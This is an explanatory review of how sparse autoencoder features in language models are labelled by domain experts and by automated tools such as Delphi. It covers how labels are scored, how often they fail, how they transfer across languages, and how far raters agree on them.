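# Domain experts without machine-learning training as interpreters of language model internals

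## What a feature is and what a person who labels one sees

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its output by studying the activity inside it. In language models, a common method breaks this activity into thousands of components called features and gives each one a label, which is a short description such as "anticoagulant activity and medications". The method's developers are mostly machine-learning specialists, but many features concern other subjects, and a label about anticoagulants or civil procedure may need a reader who knows pharmacology or law. Such a reader is a domain expert, meaning a person trained in the subject of the text or data but not in machine learning.

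### From text to lists of numbers

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a series of layers. Each layer recalculates every token's list, partly by mixing in information from earlier tokens, so the list for "discharge" in a hospital letter ends up different from the one in a battery manual. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's score, the more likely the model is to produce it next.

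*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the sizes of several models that researchers study. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers and 768 numbers per token; Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. Protein and cell models belong to the same family but process amino-acid residues or genes instead of words.

Each number in such a list is the output of one neuron, a unit inside a layer. Most neurons respond to a mixture of concepts, so an expert can't simply go down the list and name one concept for each. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

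The leading explanation is superposition. A list of 768 numbers has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, so a model that gave every concept its own separate direction would soon run out. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on synthetic data and showed that when each concept is rare, a network can store more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. This overlap causes interference: when one concept is present, others faintly appear to be present too. Any single neuron then carries part of the signal for many concepts.

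Superposition may not account for every mixed neuron. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common kinds of text, each followed by its own token. If the neuron turns on for only one kind, the network predicts that kind's token perfectly and guesses among the other three, for an average loss (prediction error) of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it turns on for two kinds, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7. Training reduces the loss, so it favours the mixed neuron. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, still consider it unclear whether the superposition hypothesis is fundamentally true or just useful.

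### The sparse autoencoder

If concepts lie along overlapping directions, the task is to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that researchers train for this purpose on a large sample of lists from one layer. With *x* for one such list, it does two things:

$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The top line is the encoder. It multiplies *x* by a table of learned weights and adds learned offsets to get one number per feature. The function σ, in its simplest form, then turns every negative number into zero. The resulting list, *a*, is much longer than *x* and contains the activations, which measure how strongly each feature is on at this token.

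The decoder is on the bottom line. Each feature's direction is its own column in the table W_dec. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's activation, then adds the results and another set of offsets to produce x̂, an approximate copy of the original list.

Training adjusts the weights to make the following sum small, here in the form that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used:

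$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert a \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the original list and the copy. The second is the sparsity loss, the sum of all the activations times a constant α that the researcher picks. Each unit of activation adds α to the total loss, so switching a feature on lowers the total only if it reduces the reconstruction loss by more than it adds to the sparsity loss. A larger α leaves fewer features on and makes the copy worse. *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models in Medicine* (Margetis et al., 2026), a primer for clinicians, describes two newer ways to limit the number of active features. TopK autoencoders keep only the *k* strongest features, and JumpReLU autoencoders learn the threshold an activation must pass.

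In Cho and colleagues' study, the autoencoders for GPT-2 Small have 24,576 features per layer, 32 times the length of the list of numbers they take apart. Few features are active at once. For example, one autoencoder with 16,384 features has an average of about 70 active per token, according to its settings on Neuronpedia, a public website that displays features.

The training loss doesn't measure meaning, so a feature comes out of training with an index number and no name, and it may help the reconstruction without matching any concept a person would recognise. Sharkey and colleagues therefore treat every label as a hypothesis until someone has tested it. They also point out that when researchers replaced part of GPT-4's internal activity with the output of an autoencoder with 16 million features, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.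 The information lost in the reconstruction doesn't appear on any feature page, so no expert will be asked to label it.

### A feature page

A labeller usually sees a feature as a web page. For example, Neuronpedia's page for a feature related to legal text lists several dozen short passages in order of activation. The page marks one word in each passage and shows the feature's activation on that word.

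| Activation | Marked word | Part of the passage |
|---|---|---|
| 7.35 | Exxon | "to initiate an investigation of ExxonMobil" |
| 7.26 | intellectual | "the exception for intellectual property law" |
| 6.83 | teacher | "a felony conviction holds this teacher accountable" |
| 6.22 | flying | "pleaded guilty to flying without a licence" |
| 3.21 | securities | "prosecution of serious securities law violations" |
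| 1.17 | Oswald | "Oswald was a mediocre marksman at best" |

The page also has two existing labels. One is "references to legal entities and cases"; the other describes company names and legal terms, "especially related to intellectual property". The second label probably includes intellectual property because "intellectual" is the marked word in four of the eight strongest passages. All four appear to concern the same exception in one US statute, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. A lawyer might notice that the strong activations tend to fall on the person or thing a legal action is about, such as the company under investigation, the teacher with the conviction, or a project that opponents want a court to stop. Neither label includes this pattern. It is also a hypothesis, but it is narrower than "legal entities and cases" and easier to prove wrong.

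Passages that activate a feature weakly matter because a labeller who saw only the strongest ones would think the feature more specific than it is. Bricken and colleagues found that 98% of tokens were in Arabic script when the activation of an Arabic-script feature was above 5, but only 25% were when it was barely active. But strong activations change the model's output more, at least in the one-layer model they studied, so a label that fits only strong activations still covers much of what the feature does.

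The source of the passages also matters. The examples for the site's medication feature, for instance, come from 36,864 extracts, each 128 tokens long, from a general text collection. A clinician who reads them sees medicine as it appears in that collection, which may not resemble a hospital's own notes. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment on an earlier language model, BERT, in which annotators gave very different meanings to the same direction depending on which dataset the examples came from.

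A panel next to the passages shows the words that the feature promotes. The software takes the feature's direction from the decoder, runs it through the step that turns lists of numbers into vocabulary scores, and puts the words whose scores rise most at the top. On Neuronpedia's page for an anticoagulant feature, these words include "clotting", "bleeding" and "INR". A clinician knows INR as the blood test for monitoring warfarin, but a lay reader might pass over it.

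The panel is often much less helpful. Another page on the site has the label "Blood clots and coagulation", but its list of promoted words is mostly fragments of program code, such as "IntentFilter". In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) tried to count how often the panel makes sense. They tested whether a feature's ten most promoted tokens were close in spelling, and close in meaning as the model represents it, and whether the effect was concentrated on few tokens. In two Gemma 2 models from Google, about a quarter of features passed. The exact share depends on cut-offs they chose after looking at samples, though the pattern across layers held when they changed the cut-offs. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no early-layer features passed, but more than half did in the last layer. Liu and Deng suggest that early-layer features in that model specialise in recognising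 words in the input, which a list of promoted words cannot show. They also point out that a feature can affect what the next layer attends to without corresponding to any recognisable word, so a feature may be meaningful even if an expert finds its panel unreadable.

Most feature pages already have a label when a person opens them, usually written by a language model from a set of short excerpts. A feature can have conflicting labels. For example, one feature has one label about blood clotting or genetic disorders and another about human ancestry and evolution, and its promoted tokens ("andise", "opter") don't help a reader choose between them.

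The remaining two parts are interactive. In a test box, the labeller can type a sentence and see how strongly the feature activates at each word. With a steering control, the labeller can raise or lower the feature while the model writes. The software changes the feature's number in the list *a*, decodes the altered list, puts the result in place of the original and lets the model continue (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025, *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*). Turning up a feature for cats, for example, shifts the response towards cats.

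### Three claims behind one label

An expert who labels a feature "anticoagulants" could be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for another.

A label may be a claim about inputs, such as that text about anticoagulants switches the feature on. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) define the strict version of this claim, which is that the neuron is on for all the text the label describes and for no other text. By that standard, the anticoagulant label fails if the feature stays off at a mention of heparin or comes on for an unrelated drug.

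The label may instead be a claim about output, that turning the feature up makes the model more likely to write about anticoagulants. What switches a feature on can differ from what it promotes, because the encoder weights determine when it is on and the decoder weights determine what it adds. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) describe a feature that comes on mainly in text about business and competition, and that promotes the idea of war. Someone who saw only the passages would label it "business competition", and someone who saw only the effect would label it "war", but the two together suggest "trade war" and "bidding war". Across several models, labels written from passages were usually better at predicting what switches a feature on, and labels written from promoted words were better at predicting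 its effect, with gaps of up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Even a correct output label has limits, since steering effects can vary with the prompt and sometimes run against the intended direction, as *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) notes from earlier work.

The most ambitious claim is that the model uses the concept in its reasoning. A feature might activate at every mention of warfarin, make "bleeding" more likely as the next word, and still play no part when the model recommends a dose. Huang and colleagues distinguish information that a model encodes from information that it uses. To test for use, they gave a model prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", replaced one neuron's value with its value from a prompt with a different year, and checked whether the answer changed to match. They found no evidence that neurons with highly rated automated labels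 carried the concepts in those labels. The study tested single neurons in an older model, so its results may not apply to autoencoder features.

The usual way to check a feature is ablation, which means setting its activation to zero and seeing what changes. Cho and colleagues did this with the simplest features, which respond to a single word. Removing one lowered the model's score for that word in 178 of 208 combinations of model, autoencoder and layer. But with one family of autoencoders, LlamaScope, the word recovered to within twice its previous rank 96 to 98% of the time, which suggests that other parts of the model could largely make up for the loss. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) brings ablation closer to reasoning by applying the same autoencoder both when a model makes a prediction and when it writes out its reasoning, so that the features in use can be compared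 and then removed.

The passages and the test box on a feature page show which inputs activate the feature, while the promoted words and the steering control show how it affects output. None of them settles whether the model uses the concept. Steering comes closest, but it shows what happens when a person forces the feature to a level it may never reach in ordinary use.

### Four jobs for an expert

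Domain experts can join this process at different points, but their most familiar job is to write a feature's label from the passages. Margetis and colleagues imagine physicians labeling a feature that activates on "chest pain", "ST segment" and "troponin". One physician might write "myocardial infarction" and another "unstable angina".

An expert can also judge a label that another person or a language model has written. The physician sees "myocardial infarction" beside the passages and decides whether it fits. Judging a label takes less time than writing one, but a physician who has already seen "myocardial infarction" might never think of "unstable angina".

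An expert can also test a label by predicting what should happen if it is right and then checking. For example, a physician knows that troponin leaks from damaged heart muscle and that a rise in it distinguishes a heart attack from unstable angina. To test the label "myocardial infarction", the physician could type in a case with chest pain, ST changes and a normal troponin result. If the feature stays strongly on, the label is too narrow.

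In the last job, the expert supplies concepts before anyone looks at a feature, for example by marking up a set of texts or compiling a database. Researchers then search for features that match those concepts. Sharkey and colleagues treat starting from a concept and looking for the matching component as a separate approach to interpretability from labelling, which starts from the component. The expert may never see a feature page. This approach also limits what researchers can find, because a feature that matches none of the supplied concepts stays unnamed.

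"Expert validation" in a study can mean any of these jobs. A physician who approved the label "myocardial infarction" confirmed that it fits the passages shown. Only the physician who typed in the normal troponin result tested whether the label could be wrong.

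## How automated labels are made, scored and compared with human ones

At five minutes per feature, an expert would take about 1,365 hours to label the 16,384 features of one small autoencoder. Researchers therefore leave most of the labeling to language models. This practice, called automated interpretation, produces most of the labels that experts find on feature pages.

The practice dates from 2023, when Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI showed GPT-4 passages that activated a neuron in the older GPT-2 and had GPT-4 write a short explanation of the neuron. In July 2024 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, described a cheaper version for autoencoder features. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) developed it further in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* and released it as a free software library called Delphi.

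### From passages to a label

Delphi begins by running the model on a large body of text and recording where each feature is on. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens of general text, cut into extracts of 256 tokens. In an autoencoder with 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 9B, 15% of the features in an average layer never came on, and 30% came on no more than 200 times. When they used a text collection closer to the model's training data, only 1% never came on. A feature for a rare disease or an obscure point of court procedure could easily go unlabelled if the collection contains little medicine or law.

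For each remaining feature, the software picks 40 passages in which the feature is active. It marks the activating words, lists their activations after each passage and sends everything to a language model, here Llama 3.1 70B. It instructs the model to describe the pattern briefly, without listing possible interpretations, and uses the answer as the label.

Each passage is only 32 tokens long, or about two dozen words, so Paulo and colleagues expect the method to do badly on features that depend on longer stretches of text. For instance, 32 tokens of a patient's notes would probably be too few to identify a feature that tracks whether kidney function has worsened since admission.

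The choice of passages also changes the label. For a feature related to the word "buffer", the passages that activated it most strongly led to a label about things that separate or protect. Passages from the whole range of activations led to a broader label that also covered "buff" and "Buffy", and it predicted the feature much better. For a feature about food and leftovers, the strongest passages gave a good label about food, while the wider selection gave a vague one about prepositions and articles. The wider selection works better on average, but either can produce a poor label.

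Paulo and colleagues found that labels from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, scored only slightly higher than those from Llama. Having the model reason step by step before answering made no significant difference.

### Detection and fuzzing

The language model will write a label even when the passages have nothing in common, so each label needs a score. Bills and colleagues scored labels by simulation, in which a language model used only the label to predict the neuron's activation on every word of a passage. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Simulation took so much computing that researchers usually ran it on only a few passages per feature.

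Detection uses yes-or-no predictions instead of numerical ones. A second language model, the judge, receives the label and a mix of passages and predicts whether each one activates the feature. Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating passages per feature, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and 100 that did not activate it. A label unrelated to the feature scores about 50%.

A smaller version shows how the score works. Suppose a feature comes on at the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't", an example EleutherAI discusses. The judge sees eight passages: two with "don't stop", two with "won't stop" and four random ones on other subjects. The last column of the table shows what happens if passages about a bus stop and a stop sign replace two of the random ones.

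| Label | Right on the 4 activating passages | Right on the 4 random passages | Detection score | Score with the two harder passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 4 | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| the word "stop" | 4 | 4 | 100% | 75% |
| "stop" after "don't" | 2 | 4 | 75% | 75% |

The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, since the feature ignores bus stops, but it scores the same as the exact label because random passages seldom contain the word. A label that is too narrow loses points even with random passages. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random passages can't show whether a feature responds to a word everywhere or only in one context. They suggest harder passages, drawn from features with similar directions, as a possible remedy.

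Fuzzing tests the label on individual words. The software marks words in each passage, correctly in some and wrongly in others, and the judge decides whether the marks fit the label. In "I won't stop asking", a mark on "stop" is correct and a mark on "asking" is not.

The two scores can differ widely. One feature in Gemma 2 9B had a label about verbs that link a subject to additional information, and it activated on "is" in sentences such as "This is needed because". The label scored 90% on fuzzing and 43% on detection. In fuzzing, the software marked "is", so the judge could see that it was a linking verb. But almost any passage contains a linking verb, so the label gave the judge little help in detection, where the task was to pick out the passages that activate the feature.

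Scoring costs much more than labelling. At 2024 prices, Paulo and colleagues put the cost of a million labels from Llama at $200. Scoring 100,000 features with the same model as judge cost $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing, mainly because the judge has to process 17,000 to 20,000 tokens per feature. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, detection cost about $5,500 and fuzzing about $6,200, and word-by-word simulation would have cost about $219,000. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports spending $5 to label 540 features and $45 to score them.

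### How often the labels fail

Parkhamchuk and Payne, two researchers in an AI safety mentoring programme, checked Delphi's labels by hand for the first 50 features of an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B. They considered a label good if it accounted for most of the feature's activations, took one or two short sentences, held up on edge cases and weak activations, had clear limits, and mentioned any clear effect on the model's output. Nineteen of the 50 labels (38%) failed at least one criterion.

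Seven of the 19 labels were too specific or too broad for the feature, which Parkhamchuk and Payne call a sensitivity problem. Another seven described the words that switch the feature on, although the feature seemed to be output-centred, meaning that its effect on the next word describes it better. Three were unclear or too long. One used 89 words to list weekdays and time ranges, and Parkhamchuk and Payne replaced it with 14 words about time information in formal event announcements.

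Only two labels were false. One linked a feature to the word "on", but the feature responds to nouns connected with television. The other referred to "short substrings", but the pattern was tokens ending in "u". So the 38% consists mostly of labels that are incomplete or badly written. A domain expert could catch a false label by reading the passages on the page, but a label that is too broad or too narrow is harder to catch because the passages that would expose it may not be shown.

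### Human labels against automated ones

Parkhamchuk and Payne then compared three ways of labelling 27 features. The first was Delphi, and the second was an agent, a language model with tools much like Neuronpedia's. The agent could look up passages, write test sentences, steer the model being studied and revise its label. For example, to check a label about recorded evidence, it wrote sentences about music videos to see whether the word "video" was enough to activate the feature. The third was a group of human researchers who used Neuronpedia, including its test box and steering control. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the automated labels and did the judging.

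| Test | Human researchers | Agent | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 58.0% | 80.9% | 85.1% |
| Fuzzing | 58.9% | 76.5% | 78.8% |
| Embedding | 85.9% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Average of the three | 67.6% | 81.6% | 83.8% |
| Features with the best score | 1 | 13 | 13 |

The summary at the top of their post gives 58% for the humans, 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi. This overstates the gap, because 58% is the human score for detection alone and the other two are averages over all three tests. The human labels were 16 percentage points behind Delphi on average and 27 points behind on detection.

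The human labels scored almost as well as the automated ones on the embedding test. This test uses a small model, rather than a judge, to measure how similar a label is to activating and non-activating passages. That makes it crude, and in Paulo and colleagues' study it matched human ratings of labels much less closely than detection or fuzzing did. Still, the human labels seem to have been about the right subjects, and they lost points on the tests where a language model had to apply them as rules.

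There are two ways to read this result. Either the human labels were worse, or the judge handles careful labels badly.

The clearest sign of a problem with the judge is a feature that activates on "so far". Delphi's label was "The phrase 'so far'", and it scored 97.5% on detection. The human label specified that the feature activates on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date", and it scored 59%. The human label covers everything in Delphi's label and adds two rarer phrases. If the non-activating passages were random, as in the standard method, few of them would contain any of these phrases, so a judge that applied both labels correctly should have given the labels about the same score. The drop of almost 40 points probably comes from how the judge read the longer label.

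Parkhamchuk and Payne think that people who investigate a feature's weaker activations often write labels that the judge has trouble using to sort passages. These activations lie below the top of the feature's range and make up more than 98% of the total. Their pattern is usually messier, so a person who investigates them adds qualifications to the label.

Another human label, about grammatical words in nonstandard uses, scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing. An uninformative label should score near 50%, the same as guessing, so this one seems to have misled the judge. Parkhamchuk and Payne found the label accurate when they tested it by hand, but scores this low could also mean that it was wrong.

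The human label for a third feature was that it anticipates a next word related to applications. That label scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's description of the inputs scored 85.5%. Detection is a poor test of this human label because the judge has to decide which passages activate the feature, and a label about the next word helps only indirectly.

Other studies suggest that detection is an imperfect measure. When Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 labels fitted their passages, the ratings had a correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.59 with detection scores. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) tested themselves without labels. They looked at five passages at a time, four that activated a feature and one that didn't, and tried to pick the odd one out. They were right 64% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.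 Across 105 features, their accuracy had a correlation of 0.77 with fuzzing scores but only 0.48 with detection scores, so a pattern that is clear to a person may still get a low detection score.

But this can't be the whole explanation, because the human labels in Parkhamchuk and Payne's experiment also scored 20 points lower on fuzzing, the better of the two measures. The evidence that the human labels were better is also weak. The researchers wrote them to meet Parkhamchuk and Payne's five criteria, and Parkhamchuk and Payne then found that the labels met them. They report no comparison by outside readers who didn't know where each label came from.

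Their third explanation is that many features have no clean one-sentence description, which limits how well any method can score. This would explain why the agent did no better than Delphi, but it doesn't explain the human scores very well. The five features where a single word made up at least half of the total activation should be the easiest to describe, yet the human labels averaged 70.0% on them and Delphi's averaged 89.5%.

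People don't always do worse. In EleutherAI's 2024 tests, one team member labelled 35 features by hand, and the team concluded that human and language-model labels were similar. It also warned that people don't necessarily write labels with detection and fuzzing scores in mind, and that a label people find good might need a different kind of score. The way the labels were written therefore probably explains much of the difference in the later experiment. A more direct test would be to give people both sets of labels and see which set helps them pick out new activating passages.

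The agent shows how a labeller behaves when it writes labels to raise its score. On one feature it tested four theories, then made 45 attempts at rewording its label for a gain of 2%. It rarely used steering, because what it learned from steering didn't raise its scores. As Parkhamchuk and Payne adjusted the agent's instructions, its labels became more like Delphi's. A simple script that tried several styles of label and kept the highest-scoring one beat both Delphi and the agent.

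Other agents have done better. *Automated interpretability and feature discovery in language models with agents* describes a system that proposes competing labels and tests them with specially written prompts. Its labels for Gemma 2 models were better than single-attempt labels. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* explores the related idea that some features seem impossible to explain only because people and models usually get one attempt. But extra attempts are expensive. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, while a Delphi label with both scores cost little more than a cent at 2024 prices.

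The people in this experiment were interpretability researchers, not domain experts, and they knew how autoencoders behave and how to use the tools. The features that Parkhamchuk and Payne describe are about phrases, dates and grammar, where a pharmacologist or a lawyer would have no special advantage. The 67.6% is therefore not an estimate of how a clinician would do. A limited search found no study that compares domain experts' labels with automated ones on the same features of a text model.

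The scoring problem could still affect experts. Suppose a feature activates on mentions of warfarin and related drugs but not on heparin, which also prevents clotting but works differently. A pharmacologist might label it "vitamin K antagonists, not heparin", while a language model might label it "blood thinners". If the labels were scored on random passages, which rarely mention heparin, the less accurate one would probably score just as well or better.

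### Labels from a feature's effect

The standard method labels output-centred features poorly because Delphi doesn't use the words a feature promotes. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the features they examined were output-centred, and that automated methods mislabelled all of them.

EleutherAI gives an example from Pythia, a small model. One feature activated on various function words and punctuation marks, and Llama found no pattern in them. The feature promoted words such as "her", "she" and "herself". When Llama was given this list, it revised its label to include female pronouns.

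Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried two ways of labeling a feature from its effects alone. One starts from the list of promoted words on the feature page. The other runs the model on 32 random snippets, forces the feature to a high activation and records which words gain or lose the most. A language model then turns either list into a label. For Gemma 2 models, both methods needed at most a hundredth of the computing used to search for activating passages.

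In one test of whether a label described a feature's effect, the model continued prompts such as "I think" with that feature turned up, and then with each of two other features turned up instead. A judge read the label and chose which of the three sets of texts matched it, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. For one group of Gemma 2 features, labels based on passages passed 49% of the time and labels based on promoted words 57%. For Gemma 2, labels that a language model wrote from the passages and the effects together beat the best single method by 6 to 10 points, both at predicting what activates a feature and at predicting its effect.

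Gur-Arieh and colleagues also read both kinds of label for 100 features. The two labels were similar for 41 features. For 23, they described different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23, the promoted words gave a more general version of the concept in the passages. The labels for the remaining 13 had no clear connection. An expert who sees only the passages could therefore miss something about more than half of these features.

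A feature's effects can also help researchers find text that activates it when nothing in the text collection does. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts for features that had no activating text on Neuronpedia, based on the words each feature promotes or suppresses. The prompts activated 62% of the features in one part of the model and 9% in another. Most of the successful prompts were single words, so the experiment doesn't show that these features respond to ordinary sentences.

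The list of words a feature promotes seems to reflect what the feature does, at least when the words form a coherent group. Liu and Deng removed features with coherent lists and measured how much the score of the top word changed. They did the same with comparison features that were active at the same positions but had incoherent lists. Removing the coherent feature had the larger effect in 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer.

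### The same label in another language

An automated label describes the passages in the text collection, which are mostly in English for many models. Serbian offers an unusually clean way to test whether the label holds for other text, because it is written in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets and software can convert one into the other without changing a word.

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) used 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, along with reworded versions checked by native speakers. Karne looked for features in Google's Gemma 3 27B that came on for both the English original and the Russian rewording of a sentence, and whose Neuronpedia labels described subject matter, such as "diseases and conditions". If such a label is right, the feature should also come on for the other versions of the sentence. The table shows how often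 the feature did not come on for those versions.

| Layer | English, reworded | Russian | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the features failed to respond to Serbian about four times as often as to reworded English. One feature, labelled "Olympic athletes", responded to three versions of a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier but not to the fourth, which was in Serbian Cyrillic.

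The gap between English and Serbian is partly built into the method, because Karne chose features that were already active for English and Russian, so he treats its size as an upper limit. The comparison between the two alphabets doesn't have this problem. In layer 53, the features failed to activate on Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as on Latin, although the language, wording and meaning were identical. Karne also checked the features only at the last token of each sentence. A feature that came on at "skier" and went off before the end would count as a miss, so the table probably exaggerates how often a feature stays off for a whole sentence.

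Karne suggests that the cause is training data. Serbian makes up roughly 0.2% of web pages, compared with 40 to 45% for English, and most Serbian text online is in the Latin alphabet. Labels from two language models, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash Lite, showed nearly the same gap between the alphabets, which suggests that the problem is in the features and that a better labeller would not remove it. Karne proposes that labelling software draw its passages from several languages, or flag features that behave inconsistently across translations.

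Feature pages include no warning about any of this. A Serbian clinician who relied on a label such as "diseases and conditions" would have to enter sentences in both alphabets to find out whether the label holds for hospital notes. The problem also affects experts who work only in English, because the features missed between 7 and 15% of reworded English sentences with the same meaning.

### Labels without passages

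Some newer methods skip the passages and train a language model to describe its own internal activity. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) do this for autoencoder features in *SAEVerbalizer*. They give the model a fixed prompt asking for an explanation and, while the model processes it, add the feature's direction to the internal activity at one layer. They then train the later layers to produce the feature's label. The training set had between 12,000 and 48,000 features with labels from Neuronpedia, after a language model had filtered out the poor ones. After training, the model can label a new feature from its direction alone, without searching through millions of tokens.

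Meng and colleagues had a judge compare the new labels with Neuronpedia's for features outside the training set. Agreement depended heavily on the model's size and the layer. With the largest model (27 billion parameters), the labels agreed for 52% of features at layer 16 but only 27% at layer 53. With the smallest (1 billion), they agreed for at most 6% in the last layer tested. Agreement with the largest model reached about 80% for a selected group of well-labelled features that the autoencoder's training had given priority.

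These percentages measure agreement with Neuronpedia labels, which are themselves automated descriptions of passages. If a label leaves out a feature's effect on the output, a model that learns from that label will probably leave it out too. Disagreements are also hard to interpret, since either label could be better.

Natural language autoencoders, which Kit Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026, describe the model's whole internal activity at a token instead of one feature at a time. One part turns the list of numbers representing that activity into text, and another tries to rebuild the list from the text, so training needs no human or automated labels. Neuronpedia has also used one to label single features by feeding it their directions. This goes beyond what the systems were trained to do, which is to describe whole lists of numbers and not single directions. Karne adds that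 their descriptions, like ordinary labels, could be accurate for the inputs they were based on and wrong for others.

A label written from a direction is also harder for a domain expert to check, because it comes with no passages as evidence. A clinician would have to find or write some before judging it. If the label was written from passages, the clinician can read the same 40 passages and disagree with it.

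## How far people agree when they name or judge a feature

Two clinicians may read the same 40 passages behind a feature's label, and one may accept the label while the other rejects it. If experts often disagree like this, one expert's verdict is weak evidence about a feature. When experts judge a label, they answer yes or no, so an analyst can count how often their answers match. Agreement is harder to measure when experts name a feature in their own words, because someone must first decide whether "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" count as the same answer.

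### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two clinicians read the same 100 passages and decide whether each one fits the label "anticoagulants".

| | Second clinician: yes | Second clinician: no |
|---|---|---|
| First clinician: yes | 5 | 5 |
| First clinician: no | 5 | 85 |

They give the same answer for 90 passages, so their raw agreement is 90%. But each of them said no 90 times, and two people who say no that often will mostly match even if neither reads the text. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

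$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p_o* is the observed agreement and *p_e* is the agreement expected by chance. Each clinician says yes to 10% of passages, so by chance both would say yes to 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, and both would say no to 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. *p_e* is therefore 82%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. By a common rule of thumb, 0.44 is moderate agreement.

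Kappa can vary widely even when raw agreement stays the same. In each row of the next table, the clinicians disagree on ten passages, five in each direction.

| Both say yes | Both say no | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
| 5 | 85 | 90% | 82% | 0.44 |
| 0 | 90 | 90% | 90.5% | −0.05 |

In the last row, the clinicians' raw agreement is 90% even though they never agree that a passage is about anticoagulants. Most features are rare enough to cause this problem. If about 70 of 16,384 features are active at a time, for example, the average feature is active on only 0.4% of tokens. A study that reports only raw agreement on random passages will therefore make almost any pair of raters seem reliable.

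When a feature is rare, kappa can depend on a single passage. Suppose one clinician says yes to two passages out of 100 and the other says yes to just one of those two. Kappa is 0.66. If the second clinician changes that answer to no, kappa falls to 0. A sample with so few positive passages can't show whether the clinicians agree.

### Labels that looked clear on paper

Researchers who analyse large collections of text ran into these problems with topic models, which find groups of words that tend to occur together. Like an autoencoder, a topic model produces components without names, and people name each one by looking at the words and documents most strongly associated with it.

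Pew Research Center's *Interpreting and validating topic models* (2019) describes how a team named topics in survey answers about what gives people's lives meaning. The team began with 92 topics that seemed interpretable and wrote a short description of each. A team member then marked which sample answers fitted each description, and the team used kappa to measure agreement between these marks and the model's assignments. One topic failed because many people used the word "world" to complain about the state of the world, while others used it to say they wanted to travel the world or improve it. Including the word in the topic made the model count the travellers too, but removing it made the model miss many of the complaints.

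The team kept 31 topics. Two different researchers applied each topic's label to a random sample of 100 answers, and their agreement was too low to accept for seven of the 31. The team concluded that these seven labels were too vague or confusing, although they had seemed clear when written. Outsiders would probably have agreed less, because the labels had already passed one check and the raters belonged to the organisation that ran the survey.

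For a few of the rarer topics, even good agreement on 100 random answers was not enough. The team therefore added answers containing words related to the topic, a method described in Pew Research Center's *How keyword oversampling can help with text analysis* (2021). An analyst could do the same for a feature about anticoagulants by adding passages that mention warfarin or heparin, as long as the final calculation allows for such passages being more common in the sample than in ordinary text.

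Analysts could also adapt Pew's procedure to compare labels. If two clinicians label a feature differently, an analyst can give each label to new readers and check whether they pick the same passages. Their choices may match even when the labels share no words, or differ even when the labels sound alike.

### Careless raters and unclear labels

Some of the most detailed figures on agreement come from lay raters working with image models. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check automated labels for single neurons in two image models. In each task, the worker saw a label and 15 images and selected the images that contained the labeled concept.

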